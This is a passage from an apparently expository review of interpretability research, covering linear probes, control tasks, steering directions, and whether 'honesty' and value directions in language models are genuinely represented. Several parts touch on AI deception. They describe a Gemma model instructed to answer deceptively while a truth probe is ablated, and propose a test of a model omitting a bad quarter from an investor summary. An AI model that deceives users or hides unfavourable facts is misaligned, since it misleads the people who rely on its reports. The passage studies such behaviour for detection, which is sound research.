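That explanation also points to a weakness of control tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a model through prompts. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective method in the study, although another comparison had suggested the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. If a model's activations make words easy to recognise, they also make it easier to memorise a tag for each word, so low selectivity may partly come from the model.

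A control task for honesty has to randomise whatever recurs in the data. If the same speakers appear in both sets, a researcher could give each speaker a random label and test how well a probe learns these labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this approach for probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives each position a random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. At the layers the paper focuses on, all 50 probes beat the shuffled control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

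### Honesty or politeness?

Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property being tested. That goes too far, because a probe can be highly selective and still track the wrong property. Suppose the company's 1,000 statements are distributed as follows:

| | Polite | Rude |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 450 | 50 |
| Dishonest | 50 | 450 |

A probe that detects only politeness and labels every polite statement honest gets 900 of the 1,000 statements right, or 90%. It would get about 50% on random labels, so its selectivity is 40 points. The same probe scores only 10% on a second collection that reverses the pattern, with 450 rude honest statements, 450 polite lies and 50 of each other kind. A probe that detected honesty perfectly would score 100% on both collections.

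A classifier trained on the first collection can learn the same shortcut and fail in the same way. People trained its output to match honesty labels, so 90% of its answers on the second collection are errors, and fixing them means retraining the network. The language model hasn't made an error, because nobody trained it to report honesty. Instead, the researcher gave a direction the wrong name, and a new probe fitted to equal numbers of all four kinds of statement might do better.

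Balancing the data only works for correlates that somebody has thought of. Shen and colleagues describe a similar problem with grammar. Many words almost always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe for grammatical category may be recognising words instead. They reverse the probe and predict the activations from a list of known properties, then remove one property and measure how much more of the variation in the activations goes unexplained. In our example, if removing honesty made no difference but removing politeness did, the activations would contain no linear trace of honesty beyond what politeness explains. In their text and speech models, grammar and word identity each explained some variation that the other did not. But the method can't account for properties missing from the list.

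Another approach is to examine which features contribute to a probe's score. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) did this for probes of toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*. They replaced computations in the network's layers with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but rebuild the output of a layer's computation from a few active features. They could then trace a probe's score back through the network to individual features.

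In the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, many of the most informative features tracked something narrower than the concept or something else. The top feature for sentiment was active on 87 of 100 texts, about equally strongly for positive and negative ones, so it probably detected the kind of text. A feature for reasoning responded to choices such as "formal or casual". One of the main features for truthfulness responded to the names of cities and countries, as one might expect from a dataset with false statements like "The Capital of France is Berlin". The probe may also use other information, but one would want to test it on false statements about medicine or history before calling its direction "truth".

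### Why the weights can mislead

Even a probe that reads the right concept can give a misleading picture of where the concept is. Suppose that a layer has two neurons. The first contains a signal plus noise and the second contains only the same noise:

x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

The signal s is 1 for an honest statement and −1 for a dishonest one. The best probe has weights (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ = s. For example, an honest statement with noise of 3 has the activation (4, 3), so the probe's output is 4 − 3 = 1. The second neuron has no information about honesty, and the probe uses it only to cancel the noise in the first. Its weight therefore doesn't show that it encodes dishonesty, even though the two weights are equal in size. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the first neuron alone gives the right answer only 69% of the time.

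Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, cite a correction from 2014 work by Haufe and others on brain imaging. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the activations shows which way the activations themselves vary with the probe's reading. In the example, the variances of the neurons are 5 and 4 and their covariance is 4, so the result is

(5 × 1 + 4 × (−1), 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) = (1, 0)

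This is also the direction of the difference between the average honest activation, (1, 0), and the average dishonest one, (−1, 0).

Real probes' weights can also depend on arbitrary settings. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic probes for truth to the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, using different penalties on large weights. Every probe classified at least 98% of its training statements correctly. But the probe with the strongest penalty and the probe with no penalty shared only about 4 of their 30 top-weighted sparse-autoencoder features, so which features a probe relied on depended on the penalty.

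### Reading a concept and changing it

If a probe's weights both pick up a signal and cancel noise, adding them to an activation may be a poor way to change the model's behaviour. In the two-neuron example, adding a multiple of (1, −1) would raise the signal but also lower the second neuron, which has nothing to do with honesty. Adding a multiple of (1, 0) would change only what differs between honest and dishonest statements.

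Sadeghi and Becker tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They compared a whole range of directions,

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the two classes' average activations, Σ is the covariance within classes and I is the identity matrix. With a very large λ, the direction is simply Δμ. With a smaller λ, it takes more account of the noise. In the example, w_λ is proportional to (4 + λ, −4), so it points along (1, −0.99) when λ is 0.04, (1, −0.5) when λ is 4 and (1, −0.01) when λ is 400.

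They used answers to questions from a truthfulness test, along with 2,000 positive and negative business reviews. For each direction, they measured how well it separated new examples and how much adding it changed the model's behaviour. Adding more of a direction usually has a larger effect, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences by the same amount.

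In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for reading was closer to the noise-cancelling end than the best direction for steering was. Reading worked best when λ was about equal to the average variance within classes, giving AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference in averages. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times larger than that variance. The best truthfulness probe changed the model's preference for true answers 21–64% as much as the plain difference did.

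The result for sentiment was less clear. The best probe steered about as well as the difference in averages, and a direction between the two had 27–56% more effect. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same kind of text for reading and steering. The order of the two best directions was more consistent, holding in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The study calculated its directions from a formula, so a probe trained in the usual way could behave somewhat differently.

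They also transferred directions between models, using linear maps fitted to neutral text. A transferred probe kept 81–91% of the above-chance reading performance of the other model's own probe. A transferred difference in averages kept 44–93% of the steering effect, a lower percentage than the probe's in 11 of 12 cases. Part of that loss may come from the maps, which fitted the test material less well than the neutral text. Still, a probe that works in two models is weak evidence that both models use the concept in the same way.

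### Does the model use what the probe reads?

To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations and observe the effect. The simplest intervention is to remove the direction w from the activation h. If w has length 1, this means replacing h with h − (w·h)w. For example, if h = (3, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), the reading w·h is 2.6, and the new activation is (1.44, −1.08), which has a reading of zero.

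Directions other than the probe's may also carry the concept. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes *iterative nullspace projection*, which removes one probe's direction, fits a new probe to what is left, and repeats until new probes fail. If the model then does worse at a task, it probably used something the probes had found. The paper also describes *activation patching*, in which a researcher saves the model's activations on "The capital of France is", then runs the model on "The capital of Germany is" and replaces one activation with its saved counterpart. If the answer changes from "Berlin" to "Paris", the replaced activation carried information that affects the answer.

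Removing a direction does not show what the direction means. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) cites the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's argument that iterative nullspace projection can't distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from a confounding one. If a probe fitted to the company's statements detects politeness, removing its direction may well change the model's behaviour, but that change would show that the model uses politeness.

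Tiwari and colleagues tested a truth probe on the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They gave the model factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively, and it replied "True" or "False". Using the activations just before the reply, the probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers then ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder, first by |w·d_i|, the alignment between the probe and the feature's direction, and then by the slope of the difference between the "True" and "False" logits with respect to each feature's activity. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one.

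They then removed groups of 16 features and recorded how often the model's answer changed:

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest slope for the answer | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Largest contribution to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

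The features most aligned with the probe affected the probe more than the features high in both rankings did, but affected the model's answers only half as much. So one can't identify the features that drive the answer by comparing directions with the probe's weights. However, the researchers also used the probe to choose the most effective group, by considering how active each feature was as well as its alignment. Activity matters because a feature adds its activity times its alignment, f_i(w·d_i), to the probe's reading. A feature with an alignment of 0.5 adds nothing when it is inactive, while one with an alignment of 0.1 and an activity of 20 adds 2.

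Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the model used it to some extent. The paper's title therefore overstates the case against this probe. The gap in the paper's main comparison was also smaller when the researchers chose features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Removing features high in both rankings then changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for features high only in the probe's ranking.

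In a run with 800 statements, removing the 16 features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. The model mostly became more inclined to answer "False", whereas removing part of a switch for honesty might have affected lies and truths differently. The researchers interpret this shift as the loss of evidence for "True", but it would also fit a direction that partly tracks a tendency to agree. The study covers one model and one layer, so other models may behave differently.

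Palit and colleagues compared what feeds a probe with what feeds the model's next token. A model might read a harassment report that quotes an insult and continue with a harmless word such as "removed", for example. A probe could detect the toxicity even though the next word doesn't express it. For each text, the researchers traced one set of features that contributed to the probe's score and another that contributed to the next token, then removed the features found in only one set or in both. The results for Gemma 2 were:

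| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Feed only the probe | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Feed only the next token | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Feed both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Removing the features specific to the toxicity probe cut its score by 60% and never changed the next token. The researchers conclude that "knowing and saying" rely on separate pathways. The truthfulness results fit this conclusion less well, because most of that probe's score depended on features that also contributed to the next token. In the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, removing the features specific to the truthfulness probe didn't lower its score.

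The experiment also tested only the effect on the next token. Training can lead a model to record information that becomes useful much later in a text, as the earlier discussion of pre-caching showed. A record of toxicity that has no effect on "removed" might still affect what the model writes two sentences later.

### What would it take to represent honesty?

Philosophers usually ask for more than readable information before they say that a state represents something. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, drew on this tradition to propose criteria for language models. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets them out, a pattern of activations represents a property in a task if it meets three conditions:

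- *Information*: the pattern carries information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the pattern can be wrong about the property for some input.

Millière and Buckner say that ordinary probing provides evidence only for the first condition. They compare it to working out a word from the ripples made by throwing its block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might manage this, but that wouldn't mean that the pond represents the word.

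*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) illustrates the third condition with a small network in which one unit tracks whether two faces have the same expression. If both faces are smiling and a researcher sets this unit to 0, the unit has the wrong value, which makes the network's output wrong. The equivalent test for honesty would be to lower the honesty reading for a truthful witness and check whether the model then treats her as a liar, for instance by giving "lied" a higher probability.

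*Representation in large language models* objects that the third condition, as Harding motivates it, ties errors in a representation too closely to failures in behaviour. A system can perform well on a particular task with a mostly inaccurate representation, or fail with an accurate one because other parts of the system use it badly. The paper also argues that a representation should help explain behaviour across a range of tasks. A direction that affected only "True" and "False" answers in one format would be a weak candidate for a representation of truth, even if its effect there were large.

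None of this tells us which property the direction represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state in someone's brain occurs when they see a dog, but also a horse in poor light. Intuitively, the state means "dog" and is mistaken about the horse, but its causes fit the meaning "dog or horse in poor light" equally well, and then it is never mistaken. A language model's honesty direction raises the same difficulty. If it gives a high reading for a polite lie, it might represent honesty and be wrong, or represent something like "sounds trustworthy" and be right.

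One answer is that a state's meaning depends on its function. Some philosophers derive that function from evolution, which doesn't help with language models, but Landau and Keren point out that on Nicholas Shea's theory it can also come from learning or design. Training adjusted the classifier's output whenever it disagreed with the honesty labels, so there is a good case that the output's function is to indicate what the annotators called honest. Training a language model instead reinforces a direction for whatever it contributes to predicting text. If sounding trustworthy predicts the next words better than being honest does, the direction's function may be to indicate trustworthiness, even if a researcher labels it "honesty".

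A stricter standard would also exclude many labelled features. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) requires a wrong state to count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not only in an outside observer's judgement. After training, nothing inside an honesty classifier registers that it has classified a lie as honest. Only people who compare the output with a label can see the mistake. The label gives people a standard for checking the output, but it doesn't show that the network has a concept of honesty.

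There may be no sharp boundary between having such a concept and lacking it. Williams and colleagues describe work by the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein, who proposed four criteria for when a language model's internal states count as beliefs and argued that models can meet them to different degrees. The label "honesty" would be much better justified for a direction that still tracks honesty when a correlation in the data is reversed, and that changes the model's behaviour as expected across several tasks, than for one that only has a high probe score.

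## What have studies of value directions in language models shown?

Studies of value directions have shown that language models encode whether a text concerns a value such as integrity or equality, and that adding a value direction to a model's activations can change its answers. There is less evidence that these directions separate acts that respect a value from acts that violate it. None of the main studies shows that a value direction guides a model's choices when the prompt doesn't bring up the value.

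Someone who says that a model "has an integrity direction" might be making any of these claims:

- *Relevance*: the direction separates texts about integrity from other texts.
- *Accordance*: the direction separates acts that show integrity from acts that violate it.
- *Steering*: changing the activations along the direction changes the model's answers.
- *Guidance*: the direction affects what the model does when nobody mentions integrity and nobody changes its activations.

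Suppose a critic finds a novel mediocre but praises it because good reviews get her early access to new books. The story is about integrity, but the critic violates it. The story should therefore score high on a direction for relevance to integrity and low on a direction for accordance with it.

### Telling which texts concern a value

The critic's story is adapted from an example in *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026). *BACH-V* studied ten values in six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The values included patriotism, equality and curiosity, but also satiety and rest. For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences that used the value's name and 400 unrelated ones. A language model then explained each sentence in up to 80 words. (The main text says this was GPT-4o, but the appendix says that each tested model wrote its own explanations.) GPT-4o scored every word of the explanations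 from 0 to 6 for how much it brought the value to mind. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict these scores. The scores are rough. In one explanation of patriotism, "nation" scored 4, while "loyalty" and "that" both scored 3.

The probes nevertheless worked on quite different texts. On stories about concrete events, the probe for a story's own value gave higher average readings than the other nine probes in all six models. One story about curiosity describes children deciphering a diary they found in an attic, and never uses the word "curiosity". This is good evidence that the probes respond to a value's relevance to a text. Another test applied the probes to the models' reasoning about decisions, but the prompt told the models to analyse each scenario "only from the perspective of human-value", so their reasoning probably mentioned the value.

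*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined three OLMo models that had only been pretrained. It used Moral Foundations Theory, which comes from psychology and divides moral concerns into six foundations: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to separate moral sentences from neutral sentences with a similar topic, length and structure. In the one-billion-parameter model, all six probes reached 100% accuracy at their best layer, but each test had only 16 sentences, so the true accuracy could be as low as 79%.

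The six directions had an average cosine of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts such as tense and sentiment, so they share something but are far from identical. Reblitz-Richardson points out that the shared part might be emotional charge rather than morality. The study didn't test this. The labels also mark whether a text is relevant to a foundation, and each foundation covers both a virtue and its violation, such as care and harm. The probe therefore only has to separate text about either one from neutral text.

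The study also trained probes on 300 dilemmas, such as a nurse breaking the rules to relieve a dying patient's pain. About 12% of a typical dilemma direction lay in the plane of the two conflicting foundations, compared with 4.4% for unrelated pairs of foundations. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the tension between the two foundations rather than a judgement already made. But the labels only distinguished dilemmas from neutral texts, so these probes couldn't have detected a judgement.

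### Telling whether an act accords with a value

*Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) is the study that comes closest to testing accordance. It covers twelve Chinese social values, including the rule of law, patriotism and friendliness. Each example describes a dilemma with two possible actions, one that upholds the value and one that sacrifices it. The researchers averaged the activations for each kind of action and took the difference as the value's direction. In Qwen3 8B, the activations for the two kinds of action formed separate clusters. The topic can't explain this difference, because both actions belong to the same scenario.

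However, a direction for integrity might instead track selfishness, because in the study's design the value is sacrificed for short-term or personal gain. One could check this with unselfish violations of integrity, such as lying to protect a colleague.

The researchers then added these directions to the activations of four models and had the models rate their agreement with the value-aligned action. Starting scores were mostly between 80 and 94, and the average across four languages rose by 5.87 points. The three largest gains came in the three settings with the lowest starting scores. Mistral 7B in Chinese, for example, went from 63.55 to 83.40, while Qwen2.5 32B gained only 1.26 points on average. These results support the steering claim, at least on new dilemmas of the same design.

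### Changing a model's answers

Zhang and colleagues also steered their models by adding multiples of the probe's weights to the activations while the model read a text. In one story, two jewel thieves work together flawlessly. Qwen3 8B normally described this story as unrelated to cooperation, but after steering it described the story as related. When the same model was steered towards integrity, it started to describe the critic's story as related to integrity, on the grounds that her review could be seen as compromising it. The direction made the model more likely to treat integrity as relevant, as one would expect from the labels used to train the probe.

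Steering also changed Llama 3 8B's answers to multiple-choice questions. One question asked how to respond to a foreign friend who wants to discuss a conflict between the two countries. The model normally chose to discuss it and acknowledge both sides, but when steered towards patriotism, it chose to change the subject and emphasise the good points of one's own country. Such answers can be hard to score. In another published example, the model answered "A" but then gave the text of option B.

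Steering had no clear effect when the texts were abstract descriptions of values. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as "stable anchors" in the model. A simpler explanation, which the paper partly recognises, is that the models were almost certain about the abstract descriptions, whereas the researchers had removed the stories with near-certain answers. The same steering can therefore have a large effect on the stories and almost none on the descriptions. For example, if steering adds 2 to the logit for "yes", a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.88. But if half of the descriptions start at 0.999 and half at 0.001, their average only moves from 0.500 to 0.504.

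### When steering one value moves another

Values are related, so steering towards one may affect others. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged human values in a circle, with compatible values such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting ones such as self-direction and conformity on opposite sides. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether steering directions follow this circle. They used a version with 20 values, 18 degrees apart. If two values are k steps apart, the predicted cosine between their directions is

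cos(18° × k)

The predicted cosine is 0.95 for neighbouring values, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. The researchers calculated a direction for each value from pairs of answers to the same question, one based on the value and one neutral. They subtracted the average of all 20 directions from each one, then compared the cosine for each of the 190 pairs of values with the prediction.

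On the pretrained version of Qwen3.5 9B, the best method, which used a sparse autoencoder, had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the theory. The plain difference in average activations reached 0.46, compared with 0.22 for the raw activations. These results are well above chance, but a correlation of 0.51 leaves about three quarters of the variation in ranks unexplained. The reported p-value, below 10⁻¹³, was calculated as if the 190 pairs were independent, although each value appears in 19 of them.

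Other methods adjust a direction until the model gives the desired answers, rather than comparing activations. The resulting directions had correlations of only 0.03 to 0.12 with the theory, yet they raised the share of value-aligned answers by 5.5 to 9.6 percentage points, compared with 9.4 to 11.7 points for the methods that compare activations. A direction can therefore steer answers about a value without reflecting how that value relates to others. The gap between the two groups was larger on Llama 3.1 8B, where the adjusted directions gained 6.0 to 7.5 points and the best of the others gained 19.9.

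Abootorabi and colleagues regard some spillover as a good sign. With the directions that followed the circle more closely, steering towards one value tended to raise accuracy on compatible values and lower it on opposing ones. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) treat spillover as an error to remove. They wanted to adjust four concerns separately in answers to climate questions: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and ethics towards future generations. For each concern, they prompted Llama 3.1 8B to adopt a matching persona and used the average change in its activations as the direction. These directions overlapped heavily, with cosines of 0.70 to 0.85.

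Suppose the directions for social justice and future generations, d₁ and d₂, both have length 1 and a cosine of 0.8. Adding d₁ also moves the activation by 0.8 along d₂. To prevent this, the researchers multiply the requested changes by the inverse of the matrix of cosines, which in this case gives

2.78 d₁ − 2.22 d₂

This vector moves the activation by 2.78 − 2.22 × 0.8 = 1 along d₁ and by 2.78 × 0.8 − 2.22 = 0 along d₂.

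They tested the correction on Llama 3.2 3B by having judges compare steered and unsteered answers. Without the correction, the judges found more emphasis on the intended concern in 55.2% of steered answers and more emphasis on the other concerns in 49.4%. With it, those figures were 56.8% and 42.9%. The gap grew from about 6 to 14 points, mostly because the other concerns received less emphasis than in the unsteered answers, so removing the overlap between directions didn't leave those concerns unchanged.

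Pan and colleagues also fitted probes that detected which concerns a question involved. The probe directions were almost perpendicular to the steering directions, with cosines of 0.01 to 0.09. They found that steering with the probe directions produced a gap of 5.8 points, about the same as the gap from the uncorrected steering directions. This contradicts their description of the probe directions as "causally inert".

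### Who wrote and labelled the examples?

Language models supplied much of the data in these studies:

| Study | Who wrote the texts | Who supplied the labels | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o, with some stories from public sources | GPT-4o | Ratings by three other language models |
| Reblitz-Richardson | Claude Sonnet 4.6, from hand-written examples | Set by the request to the model | Automatic filters, and a second test on 30 texts that people had classified |
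| Abootorabi and colleagues | People wrote most value-based answers, and Gemma 4 most neutral ones | Three crowdworkers for most of the source arguments | Manual audit of 100 generated answers, 89 of them valid |
| Pan and colleagues | Questions about climate | A language model | Probes tested on another domain |
| Xu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2, with topics from a Chinese newspaper | Set by the request to the model | Seven graduate students removed a quarter of the examples |

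If a probe on Qwen3 reproduces GPT-4o's scores for how words relate to patriotism, the two models have similar associations with the word "patriotism". Ratings by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also agreed with the probes. But those models learned from similar text and may share the same associations, including any mistaken ones, so ratings by people would be a stronger check.

The human labels used by Abootorabi and colleagues are better in this respect, but in their data people wrote most of the value-based answers and a language model wrote most of the neutral ones, so a direction might partly separate human from machine writing. Writing style is unlikely to explain the match with Schwartz's circle. Subtracting the average direction removes any difference in style that all 20 values share, and the contrast between the two groups of methods remained after a model paraphrased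 every question and answer. But the paraphrasing test repeated only the comparison with the circle, so style could still account for part of the steering gains.

Crowdworkers could also assign several values to the same argument. If they often labelled arguments with both benevolence and universalism, the two directions would be similar partly because they came from the same texts. When the researchers prioritized arguments labelled with only one value, the correlations fell but the contrast between the groups of methods remained.

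### Changes of wording, language and method

A direction can still rank texts correctly after a change of wording, even when the probe built on it misclassifies them. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on plain statements and tested them on the longer dilemmas. The probes for authority and loyalty classified the dilemmas little better than chance. Yet the moral text scored higher along the directions than its neutral partner in more than 90% of pairs on average. For example, suppose a probe classifies a text as moral when its score exceeds 1. A plain moral statement might score 1.6 and a neutral one 0.4, so the probe classifies both correctly. If a moral dilemma scores 0.7 and its neutral partner 0.2, the dilemma still scores higher, but the probe classifies both as neutral.

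The results were weaker on texts written by other people. Reblitz-Richardson calculated new directions from 30 short scenarios that psychologists had tested on human readers. Each new direction had a cosine of 0.07 to 0.21 with the original direction for the same foundation. These values are above the roughly 0.016 typical of unrelated directions in this model, but too low to treat the two sets of directions as interchangeable.

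The new directions also had a high average cosine with each other, between 0.42 and 0.62. This isn't good evidence of a shared moral component, because the study compared all 30 scenarios with the same neutral texts. In an earlier control with a smaller model, six non-moral concepts compared with one shared set of neutral texts also had a high average cosine, 0.53.

The results also depend on the extraction method. On the original sentences, probe weights and differences in averages pointed in related directions, with cosines of about 0.7. At the first layer, though, the average cosine between foundations was 0.22 with probe weights and 0.41 with differences in averages. A third method, based on principal component analysis, found directions that barely classified the sentences. The foundations therefore share a positive component under two of the three methods, but the size of that component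 differs between the two. Abootorabi and colleagues' match with Schwartz's circle also varies, with a correlation of 0.37 in one comparison and 0.50 in another for the same method on Llama 3.1 8B.

Changing the language affected the models' unsteered answers more than it affected steering. On the same dilemmas, Mistral 7B's support for the Chinese social values scored 63.55 in Chinese and 91.36 in Russian. Yet directions calculated from the Chinese texts also improved steering in the other five languages. The texts in those languages are translations of the Chinese ones, so a confusion between integrity and unselfishness would carry over to them.

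### The structure of values, or of writing about values?

Abootorabi and colleagues take a match with Schwartz's circle as evidence that a direction captures a value's meaning and its relations to other values. Zhang and colleagues go further and credit the models with "genuine value understanding". Reblitz-Richardson also thinks the models have learned real structure, but attributes it to the statistics of the training text. The most consistent pairing in that study, between care and sanctity, appeared in 10 of 16 layers. Moral Foundations Theory places care among the foundations that protect individuals and sanctity among those that bind communities. Both involve protecting something, so people may write about them in similar ways.

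The studies seem to disagree about the theory's two groups. Using a revised version of the theory, Abootorabi and colleagues found that foundations in the same group had slightly more similar directions, by 0.04 to 0.10. But six foundations are too few to settle the disagreement. There are only 10 ways to divide them into two groups of three, so the theory's division would fit best by chance 1 time in 10. The revised theory's groups of two and four allow 15 divisions, which lowers the chance to 1 in 15.

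One would also expect a match with Schwartz's circle from text statistics. People who defend tradition probably often defend conformity in the same passage, and appearing together could give the two values similar directions, as it did for neighbouring months in the toy model of Wikipedia text. One could test the two explanations on values that conflict in the theory but that people often discuss together, as they might freedom and security. The directions for such values would be similar if text statistics explain the match and opposed if the theory does.

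Two results fit the statistical explanation well. In OLMo, the average cosine between the moral foundations rose from 0.06 before training to 0.34 after 5,000 steps of next-token prediction, so the shared component doesn't require training on values. In Qwen3.5 9B, the best match with Schwartz's circle fell from 0.51 in the pretrained model to 0.33 in the instruction-tuned one. Developers use instruction tuning to influence how a model behaves, so one might expect it to make a structure that guides behaviour clearer. The drop suggests that a model's representation of human values and its behaviour can change separately, though it doesn't prove that the model ignores the structure.

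### Representing a value without acting on it

A swindler has to understand honesty well enough to know what an honest person would say. A language model that predicts what both swindlers and honest witnesses say may need a similar understanding, so finding a clear honesty direction in the model wouldn't show whether it acts like a swindler or an honest witness.

In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) makes the general point about representations that a system could answer every question about a map correctly and still be unable to map a new place. By the same reasoning, a model might classify every story about integrity correctly without giving integrity any weight in its own decisions.

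Being able to steer a model towards a value is weak evidence that the model holds it, because researchers can steer the same model towards conflicting values, such as tradition and self-direction, by changing its activations in different ways. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does this deliberately. Its list of 31 "values" includes tradition and self-direction but also toxicity and harmfulness. For each question, the system selects the six most relevant values, steers a model to write a comment from each perspective, and has another model combine the comments. On a set of health questions, this covered 35.9% of the relevant values when Llama 2 7B combined the comments, compared with 20.8% for that model on its own.

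A reward model's score is a better-grounded measure of people's preferences, because developers trained the model on people's choices and can check its scores against new ones. But the score is also only a rating of responses, and doesn't show what a language model values.

The unsteered choices in the Chinese study come closest to testing whether value directions guide a model's behaviour. But the models chose between two prepared actions, and the results don't show whether the directions influenced those choices. A better test would use an ordinary task with a prompt that doesn't mention honesty, such as summarizing for investors a year that included one very bad quarter. Researchers would remove the honesty direction from the activations and count how often the model left out the bad quarter, then do the same with random directions. If removing the honesty direction caused many more omissions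 than removing random ones, and other tasks gave similar results, that would be good evidence that the direction guides the model's behaviour.
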